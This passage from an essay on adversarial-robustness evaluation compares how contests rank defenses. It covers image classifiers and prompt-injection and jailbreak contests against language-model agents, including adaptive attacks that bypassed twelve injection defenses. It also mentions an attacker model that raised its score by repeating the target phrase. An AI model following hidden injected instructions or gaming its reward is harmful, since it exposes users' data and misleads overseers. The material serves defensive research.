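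AutoAttack's good record also depends on the admission rules, which exclude many defenses whose robustness it would overestimate. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules when a reliable standard test exists for the excluded kinds. Until then, designers of randomised defenses have to find their own attackers. The best entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, probably in part because of the rules, but designers working outside the rules haven't produced a clear rival either. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defenses, and lists adversarial training among the few survivors. It also notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of perturbation absent from training.

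## Contests on defenses for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers defend against jailbreaks with training, warnings in the system prompt, and filters on inputs and outputs. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The user is usually the victim, because an agent (a model that can use tools) may follow the hidden instructions and send out private files.

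Image contests could set a perturbation limit that defined exactly which inputs an attacker could use. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for text. An attacker can write anything, at any length, and almost every model probably fails on some text. Contests on language models instead set a goal, such as making an agent send a certain email, and measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. The number of attempts matters about as much as the perturbation limit did for images.

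Human attackers matter more in contests on language models than in contests on image classifiers. Image attackers wrote programs because people can't choose pixel changes by hand, and the programs worked well. Text comes in discrete pieces, and a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so gradients are a poor guide. One well-known gradient attack sends a model 512 queries in each of 500 steps, 256,000 in all, to find a string of about 20 word fragments. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that expert humans routinely do better by trial and error.

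### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defenses and bypassed all of them, most with a success rate above 90%. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly attacked thirteen image defenses in 2020.

Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after reading the target's responses, for up to 800 queries per task. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model makes five attempts in each of 32 sessions, and training adjusts its weights to favor attempts that scored well. Scoring is harder than for images, where the correct label is known. The reinforcement-learning attacker once learned to raise its score by repeating the target phrase. The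 researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

They tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which some of the material contains hidden instructions. For these eight, the table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the search attack. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, and the other seven protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested the remaining four defenses on different benchmarks, so the AgentDojo attack doesn't apply to them.

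| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the instructions | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | – | 100% |
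| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | near zero, as reported by its designers | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

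Most of the twelve defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo. The 80% figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's, a slightly different measure from the rest. An undefended model performed the attacker's task about as accurately.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The 1% is due more to the model than to the defense. It comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%.

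The same problem is clearer with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defense, so a contest based on that attack would give a perfect score to every defense and to the undefended model. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, and that they did not set out to rank them. They used several benchmarks and chose for each defense the attack they thought most likely to work. Even among the seven defenses that faced the same attack on the same tasks, the order depends on the model. Spotlighting has the highest attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro (99%) and the lowest on GPT-5 Mini (47%, just below PIGuard's 49%). The search attack ran only once per task, and its results vary a lot from run to run.

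PIGuard has the lowest rate in the table, but it also blocks a lot of harmless material. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard. A contest that scored only security would reward a defense for blocking harmless material.

The study also left out "plan-then-execute" systems, which might have done well. These systems decide which actions to take before reading any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add new ones. The attack was certain to fail against them in most of the chosen tasks. Nasr and colleagues fairly object that such systems suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful, but the twelve failures are weak evidence about how robust this approach is.

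### People against the same defenses

Nasr and colleagues held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the organizers inserted into material an AgentDojo agent read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then try again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. Every challenge had at least one successful attack. Participants recorded 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

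The organisers used a different task for each defense, and people didn't spend the same effort on each, so these totals don't show that prompt sandwiching is harder to beat. The prizes also rewarded short attacks. A success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, so people who had already broken a defense had a reason to break it again with a shorter text.

For each defense, the organisers ran the same task with and without it. The table gives the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but using this rate doesn't solve the problem.

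| Defense | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Across all the models tested, attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it in 17 of 30 pairs. PromptGuard is a filter that can only block text, so any text that gets past it should work at least as often without it. The filter is therefore very unlikely to have made the model two and a half times easier to fool. The difference more likely comes from the attackers. Some may have developed an attack on the undefended version and then used it on the defended one, where it succeeded on the first try. Others may have sent hundreds of ineffective attempts to only one version. Nasr and colleagues suspect that most submissions came from inexperienced participants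 and people who repeatedly resubmitted the same text.

Human participants and an automated search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The participants as a group succeeded on all 29, and the program succeeded on 69%. The group had a big advantage because up to several hundred people worked on each case, while the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two. A good human attacker therefore does somewhat better than the program and an ordinary one does worse, but a contest with hundreds of entrants needs only one good attacker to break each defense.

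### How the number of tries changes a ranking

Suppose that every try against defense P has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

With 100 tries this comes to 63%. Now suppose defense Q has a blind spot covering 20% of tasks. Any competent attack works on the first try on those tasks, and no attack works on the others. The table gives the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds at least once.

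| Tries per task | Defense P | Defense Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% |

P looks better up to 22 tries, and Q looks better from 23 onwards. A contest that reports the share of all tries that succeed would rank P ahead however many tries it allowed, because 1% succeed against P and 20% against Q. The right ranking depends on whether the defender can block an attacker after a few failures. P suits a service that can, and Q suits one that can't.

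The attention a defense attracts has a similar effect. Suppose two identical defenses each fail on 1% of tries, and attackers make 300 tries against a famous one and 30 against an obscure one. The chance of at least one success is 95% against the famous defense and 26% against the obscure one. If the contest counts any success as a break, the obscure defense will often look much stronger. The share of tries that succeed would be about equal for both, but as the contest above shows, that share also depends on who made the tries and how much they had practised.

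Real attackers learn from failures and reuse whatever works, so their attempts aren't independent. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and one early success usually leads to many more.

### Rules and rankings in three other contests

Three other contests handled attempts and attention differently. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one held at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes one involving an email assistant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute.

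| Contest | Who moves last | Attempts | Main measure of a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | Attackers | Unlimited practice, then ten guesses | Number of teams that broke it |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–2025 | Attackers, in both of two phases | No penalty for failure | Share of teams that broke it |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Attackers | Repeated, with immediate feedback | Successes per session |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Attackers, without knowing the defense | Repeated, with the agent's actions visible | Any success, and successes per submission |

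Attackers move last in all four contests, unlike in the image contests of 2017 and 2018, where each side submitted without seeing the other's entry. But what the attackers know about the defense ranges from a full description to nothing.

In the SaTML contest described by Debenedetti and colleagues, defenders had to protect a six-character secret that the organisers placed in a chatbot's instructions. A defense could add up to 512 characters of instructions and two filters that checked or rewrote the chatbot's answers. Teams submitted 72 defenses, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the chatbot still answered ordinary questions properly. Without that check, a defense could have kept the secret by making the chatbot refuse every request.

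The organisers then froze the defenses. Attackers could first practise without limit on copies that held random secrets. In the scored stage, each defense had one fixed secret, a team had ten guesses at it, and the team lost 50 points for every chat. Attackers held 137,063 chats in all, about 4% of which led to a correct guess, and they broke every defense at least once.

Each defense started with a value of 1, which the organisers multiplied by 0.85 whenever another team broke it. The team with the most valuable defense won. The ranking therefore depended on how many teams extracted the secret, regardless of how many tried, and the number of chats they needed mattered only in a tie. The 65 attacking teams attempted only 1,186 of the 2,860 possible pairings with the 44 defenses, and extracted the secret in 610, or about half. If 20 teams attack one defense and 40 attack another, and half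 of each group succeed, the first defense ends with a value of 0.20 and the second with 0.04, although they resisted equally well.

The same value also scaled the attackers' points. A team that broke an untouched defense in a single chat earned 1,020 points, as long as nobody else broke it later. The eleventh team to do the same earned 167. This gave attackers a reason to target defenses that few others had broken, whether those defenses were strong or merely neglected. It probably made the ranking fairer to popular defenses and harder on the current leader.

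All three winning defenses used decoys, which are false secrets that the chatbot gives out in place of the real one. Decoys suit a contest with ten guesses because each decoy can use up a guess. They would have helped even more if there had been no practice stage, in which attackers could learn to recognise them without penalty because most defenses used the same decoys in every chat.

The choice of secret also affected which models did well. Six of the seven best defenses used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 followed the defenders' instructions better. Hestia, one of the three winning teams, explained that an attacker who persuaded GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret could also get it to disguise the secret in complicated ways that the filters missed. Llama-2 was easier to persuade but changed the secret only slightly, so the filters caught it. A contest about something that filters can't match character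 by character might well have favoured GPT-3.5.

**LLMail-Inject.** Attackers wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant would read it, and tried to make the assistant send a message that the user hadn't asked for. They had to get past one of four defenses, or all four together:

- Spotlighting.
- Prompt Shield, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft.
- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails.
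- A judge, which is a language model with instructions to flag injections.

The organisers told attackers how the defenses worked and which steps of each attempt had succeeded, but attackers never saw the assistant's answers. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions, fewer than 1% of which succeeded at every step.

Abdelnabi and colleagues don't compare defenses by raw success rate because a team would typically work for a long time on one of the 40 combinations of defense, model and difficulty level, then carry the solution to others. If a team needed 500 emails to solve its first combination and one email each for the next five, the raw success rates would be 0.2% for the first and 100% for the others, even if all six were equally hard.

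Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore use the team success rate, the share of teams attempting a combination that eventually solve it. The table gives this rate for the last of the contest's four levels, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. At this level, the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email. The last column gives the average number of submissions successful teams made before their first success, across all settings. The researchers counted these submissions only for the three detectors.

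| Defense | Team success rate | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| Judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four | 16.6% | – |

Both measures rank the three detectors in the same order, but both are biased. The team success rate counts a team that gave up after two emails the same as one that sent two thousand. The count of submissions leaves out teams that never succeeded, so it understates the strength of a defense that stops most teams. The averages also hide large variation. If every team had the same fixed chance of success on each try, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but for Prompt Shield it is nearly five times the average.

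As a check, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran all the detectors on the 25,323 emails from the first phase that had made the assistant send the message. The judge caught 99.4% of them, the original TaskTracker 76.1% and the original Prompt Shield 60.4%. This order matches the table, and attackers' choices of target can't explain it, because every detector was tested on the same emails.

The organisers then updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's instructions, and added a blocklist for emails resembling those from the first phase. In the second phase, from March to April 2025, attackers sent another 90,916 emails, and none beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini. This was a much better result than the first phase's, but the organisers changed so many things at once that they can't tell which changes helped. Attackers also made only a quarter as many submissions as in the first phase,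 so the lack of successes is weaker evidence that the defenses are robust.

The result seems to conflict with Nasr and colleagues' report that combining several detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, but the attackers in the two studies had different information. Nasr and colleagues' participants could watch the agent think and act, and their search attack read the target's responses, while the email attackers were told only which steps had succeeded or failed. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally learns even less, so the email contest is closer to that situation. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive study is a better guide to how a defense would hold up against an attacker who could practice on a copy.

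Emails from the contest were also more effective than benchmark attacks against models that had not been in the contest. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails against Meta SecAlign, which lets through less than 5% of the attacks on existing benchmarks, and it failed on 32% of them. GPT-5, set to reason at length, failed on 22.8%. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The tasks differ, so the three Meta SecAlign figures aren't a clean comparison, but they increase with the effort behind the attacks.

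Newer models do better against a single try. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write 500 new attacks based on methods from the contest, with no feedback from the targets. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. But an attacker with a 2% chance per try would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, even without feedback.

In the Gray Swan contest of March and April 2025, participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They tried to make an agent break its own rules by talking to it or by planting text in its data. The models themselves were the defenses, and the organisers added no filters. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

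Attackers succeeded in 3.4% of attempts, and every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario. The organisers ranked the models by successes per session, which averaged 12.7%, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust by this measure. Ranking the models by whether any attack had ever succeeded would have tied all 22. The contest's success rate therefore ranges from 3% to 100%, depending on what one counts.

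The organisers hid the models' names, which should have kept attackers from favouring famous ones, but other differences in attention remained. OpenAI's o3 was added late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Attackers had presumably refined their methods on other models by then, so o3 missed the clumsy early attempts that lowered the other models' rates. The prizes may also have skewed attention, since prizes for the most successes reward attacking weak models and prizes for breaking a target first reward attacking strong ones.

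Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, so effort spent on a hard target also lowered the weaker models' scores. With only small changes, one attack text succeeded in 58% of scenarios with Gemini 1.5 Flash and in a third of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B.

After the contest, the organisers chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when attacked with a single query, and most did so in close to 100% with ten queries. A ranking based on one query therefore shows large differences between models that mostly disappear when an attacker can make ten queries.

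### Automated tournaments and repeated rounds

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025 was a tournament between attacking and defending teams. Its subject was secure, AI-assisted software development, according to Amazon's own report, cited in *RedTWIZ* (2025). One attack method that came out of it, *RedCoder* (2025), is a program that converses with a coding model over several turns to draw out code with security flaws.

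Attack programs can avoid the bias that arises when people lose interest in difficult defenses or favor famous ones, because a program can hold the same number of conversations with every defense. If every attacker meets every defender equally often, success rates compare the defenses fairly against that set of attackers. The set is small, though, and it excludes people, who found successful attacks in all 29 of Nasr and colleagues' cases, including those where the search attack failed. The ranking may therefore better reflect which defenses resist the current programs than which would resist a determined person.

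Gray Swan has since made its contest recurring. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, the arena for prompt injections held rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Its partners include government institutes in the UK and the US, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Attackers try to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money during coding, computer-use and other tool-based tasks suited to current models' abilities.

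When a contest has repeated rounds, developers can retrain their models or add safeguards between rounds, as the organisers of LLMail-Inject did between phases, and attackers then respond to the new versions. A model's rank after a round therefore partly reflects how recently its developer responded to the last set of attacks. Developers that sponsor the arena may also learn about those attacks sooner than others.

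Reflection is also taking part in a three-week public contest by Gray Swan, which offers large prizes for prompt injections against agents as companies deploy them. This contest includes the safeguards around a model, which the 2025 contest left out. A company that blocks a sender after repeated failed attacks could get credit for it if the rules let the company count attempts across a session.

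## How far rankings change from one format to another

Contests differ in their entrants, images and perturbation limits as well as in their rules, so comparing two contests can't show how much any one rule matters. Some researchers have avoided this problem by running the same defenses under several kinds of attack.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models against 15 attacks. Each attack relied on one of four things: the defense's weights, examples transferred from another model, queries that return the model's confidence in each label (score-based), or queries that return only the label (decision-based). They included several defenses that others had already broken, because they wanted to see how these would do against weaker attackers. When a defense had useless or random gradients,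 their white-box attacks used the approximations and averaging described earlier.

### Eight CIFAR-10 models under different attacks

The table gives the accuracy of the eight CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 8/255. According to the benchmark's appendix, the repeated attack takes 20 steps when it has the model's weights and 10 when it transfers from another model. NES estimates the gradient from tiny random changes to the image. NATTACK learns a distribution of changes from which a random draw is likely to fool the model. Both can query the model up to 20,000 times per image.

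| Defense | No attack | White-box, one step | White-box, 20 steps | Transfer | NES queries | NATTACK queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Convex (training with a provable guarantee) | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
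| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP (three networks trained to differ) | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 31.2% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| None | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepDefense (training with a robustness penalty) | 79.7% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Several pairs of models swap ranks when the attacker's access changes. TRADES beats RSE by 33 points under the 20-step white-box attack but trails it by 13 under NES. ADP is a point ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network under transfer attacks but 36 points behind under white-box attack. The undefended network, which a white-box attacker can fool on every image, beats Convex by nearly 14 points under transfer attacks.

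Rankings also change with the number of attack steps. After one step, ADP ties with Mądry and colleagues' network and leads Convex by 19 points, but after 20 steps it trails Convex by 22 points. RSE trails both ADP and JPEG compression after one step but leads both after 20.

Rankings can change even between two strong white-box attacks. Convex beats RSE by 11 points under the 20-step attack, but RSE leads 35.9% to 32.9% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary.

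Changing the perturbation limit reversed the ranking of the two adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues report that TRADES is more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network under white-box attack at a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both networks were trained for limits of about 8/255, well below the point where the ranking reverses. But CAAD 2018 used a limit of 32/255, which could be on either side of that point.

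For this reason, Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the limit. For each image, they search for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds. The model's accuracy at any limit is the share of images that need a larger one. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also uses these curves, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes them as the main tool for evaluating robustness. The curves are more informative than a single accuracy, but if two of them cross, neither model is more robust at every limit, so a contest that needs one winner still has to choose a limit.

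### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

Rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. One version, Kendall's tau, counts how many pairs of defenses have the same order in both rankings and how many have swapped:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same} - \text{swapped}}{\text{same} + \text{swapped}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if a white-box contest ranks five defenses A, B, C, D, E and a transfer contest ranks them E, A, B, C, D, the four pairs that include E have reversed order and the other six have kept theirs. Tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, which is close to 0 even though only E has moved relative to the others.

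The eight CIFAR-10 models form 28 pairs. The next table compares the ranking under the 20-step white-box attack with six other rankings. If two models have the same accuracy, the one whose images needed a larger median change ranks higher.

| Ranking compared with the 20-step white-box attack | Pairs swapped | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, white-box | 1 | 0.93 |
| One step, white-box | 3 | 0.79 |
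| NES queries | 3 | 0.79 |
| NATTACK queries | 4 | 0.71 |
| Transfer | 10 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 14 | 0.00 |

Both query attacks rank the models much as the white-box attack does, but the transfer attack doesn't. With only eight models, about one in five pairs of random orderings would agree at least as well as the transfer and white-box rankings do.

All three swaps under NES involve RSE, which rises from fourth place to first. The swaps under transfer involve every model except TRADES.

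Tau counts every swap equally, however small the difference in accuracy. Under transfer, the undefended network's 0.1-point lead over Mądry and colleagues' network counts as much as TRADES trailing RSE by 13 points. Tau also depends on which defenses are compared. Without the broken defenses, the transfer ranking would probably have had a higher tau, because fewer models would have been accurate only against weak attacks.

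### Weak attacks rank defenses by ordinary accuracy

The seven models other than TRADES rank in exactly the same order under the transfer attack as they do by accuracy on unaltered images. TRADES isn't quite comparable, because Dong and colleagues used it as the surrogate for the other seven and had to attack it from a different model. The transfer attack lowered each model's accuracy by only 10 to 26 points, from starting accuracies of 66% to 94%, so most of a model's score under attack was the accuracy it started with.

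The 2018 attack team's tests show the same effect without any change in the attacker's access. Sharma and colleagues ran three transfer attacks on the 2017 denoiser, the 2017 random resizing defense and two defenses of their own, a two-bit defense and one that combines random resizing with random pixel dropout. The dropout defense mislabels 22.2% of images without an attack. A one-step attack fooled random resizing 14.6% of the time, the denoiser 18.6%, the two-bit defense 26.7% and the dropout defense 46.2%. The two defenses fooled least often were also the two most accurate on unattacked images.

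The momentum attack on eight surrogates reversed the order of five of the six pairs of defenses, a tau of −0.67. The trained generator network also reversed five of the six compared with the one-step attack. The dropout defense ranked last under the one-step attack but first against the generator, which fooled it 66.7% of the time and the other three defenses at least 98% of the time.

The choice of surrogate explains much of the odd result for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate because examples built on ordinary networks rarely fool adversarially trained ones. But such a surrogate works poorly against an ordinary network. Djilani measured this on ImageNet with BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each one. The table gives the attack's success rate at a perturbation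 limit of 4/255.

| Surrogates | Undefended ResNet-50 | Swin-L, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 81.08% | 1.26% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 17.94% | 12.55% |

The defended network looks 80 points better than the undefended one with ordinary surrogates, but only five points better with adversarially trained ones. A transfer contest that used only one set of surrogates would not reveal this difference. A competent attacker would try both sets, so the fairest figure for each network is the higher of its two, which is 81.08% for the undefended network and 12.55% for the defended one.

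### Which defenses move most

Randomised defenses benefit most from being tested with query attacks. The median change per pixel needed to fool RSE was 0.293 with NES and 0.018 with the 20-step white-box attack, a sixteenfold difference. NES compares the model's outputs for images altered by about 0.001, and the noise in RSE's outputs hides the small differences between them. NATTACK samples much larger changes, which may be why it reduced RSE's accuracy to 48.6%.

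The ImageNet results in the same benchmark follow this pattern. Random resizing and RandMix, another randomised defense, were more accurate than the other models in most of the query tests. Under white-box attack, the best model was the feature-denoising network from the team that won the CAAD 2018 defense track. A contest like the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge would have had a very different winner if it had allowed randomised defenses.

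**Ensembles** do well under transfer attacks and badly under most others, as ADP did. A newer ensemble is unusual because it ranks higher under the stronger attacker. Djilani took it from the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet, where it ranked second with 58.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. It mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. Seven transfer and query attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training, which keep 25% to 38% accuracy under AutoAttack. Djilani suggests that the ordinary network makes the ensemble vulnerable, because attackers usually build their examples on ordinary networks.

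**Input filters** vary greatly in accuracy but not always in rank. JPEG compression kept 58.9% accuracy under transfer, 3.2% under white-box attack and 0% under NATTACK, yet it stayed between sixth and eighth place because other defenses always scored higher. The 2017 denoiser could drop many more places because it started in first.

The rankings of **adversarially trained** defenses change least. TRADES came first or second under all the attacks in the table, and it beat Mądry and colleagues' network under all 11 attacks that Dong and colleagues report at 8/255. The rankings of newer networks are also mostly stable. I computed tau for seven adversarially trained ImageNet networks from the success rates that Djilani gives. Their leaderboard ranking agrees closely with their ranking under the Square Attack (one swap in 21 pairs, a tau of 0.90), but much less with their ranking under the momentum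 transfer attack (five swaps, 0.52). The lower tau overstates the disagreement. The momentum attack fooled all seven networks between 0.37% and 1.68% of the time, so the swaps come from differences of a fraction of a percentage point.

### What a transfer-only result is worth

Athalye and Carlini argue that security against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense is not useful, and that many published defenses already achieve it. They also expect defenses that fail under white-box attack to fail under black-box attack.

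The CIFAR-10 benchmark supports the last claim for attackers who can send many queries. On the seven deterministic models, accuracy under NATTACK was at most 0.3 points higher than under the 20-step white-box attack. On ADP it was ten points lower, which suggests that the white-box attack was failing on that model. Hiding the weights of these seven models would have given almost no protection against an attacker with confidence scores and 20,000 queries per image.

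The claim does not hold for plain transfer. Four of the eight models had less than 15% accuracy under the 20-step white-box attack but between 58% and 72% under transfer.

An attacker who queries the defense to train a copy of it falls between these two cases. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine recent defenses against this kind of attacker. The attacker uses the defense to relabel the defense's own training images, then trains a surrogate on the new labels. The surrogate should then make many of the same mistakes as the defense. The paper also tested a version without queries, in which the attacker trains on the original labels.

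On each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy on altered images by less than 25 points over an undefended network. The defenses ranked similarly whether or not the attacker could query them and train on their answers.

Four of the nine were also among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke with white-box attacks. Three of these (ADP, k-WTA and a defense based on error-correcting codes) gave little or no protection in the black-box tests either, as Athalye and Carlini would predict. The exception, a noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, gained 31.9 points against a momentum attack on CIFAR-10, although Tramèr and colleagues had found an attack that it never detected. Its average gain on Fashion-MNIST was only 2.3 points, so its advantage may not carry over to other data.

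The case for black-box evaluation depends on what access the attacker has. Mahmood and colleagues treat it as an open question for each defense whether one that fails against an attacker with its weights might still work against an attacker without them. Djilani argues that black-box attacks matter for judging production systems, which users often reach only through an interface. Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training for a similar situation.

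Buffer Zones had the best result for this side in the nine-defense study. It runs several classifiers, each of which sees the image through its own secret transformation, and rejects the image unless they all agree. Rejection also leaves the attacker with less data to train the surrogate on, because a rejected image gets no usable label. The version with eight classifiers gained 66.7 points against the momentum attack on CIFAR-10 but lost 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images. The study didn't test what happens when an attacker learns the transformations.

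Keeping the weights secret can also protect a network that is already robust. In Djilani's tests, AutoAttack, with full access, fooled the adversarially trained Swin-L on 25.98% of images, while the best attack without the weights fooled it on 12.55%. This helps an operator who can keep the weights private, but a leaderboard that tests defenses without their weights is harder to rely on. Croce and colleagues note that a leaderboard based on RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, tends to give even higher accuracies than the designers' own evaluations.

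Athalye and Carlini are right that a transfer-only result says little about a defense's robustness in general, and the numbers above suggest that it may say little even about other transfer attacks. But an operator may reasonably care more about ordinary accuracy than they allow. Take the choice between ADP and Mądry and colleagues' network. ADP is 6.8 points more accurate without an attack and 1.2 points more accurate under transfer. Against NATTACK it is 46.2 points less accurate. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker like NATTACK, the rest are unaltered, and a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, then adversarial training is the better choice when

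$$46.2\,k\,q > 6.8\,(1-q)$$

If all mistakes count equally (k = 1), this requires about 13% of all inputs to be attacks, a share few services would ever reach. If a successful attack counts a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake, 0.15% is enough.
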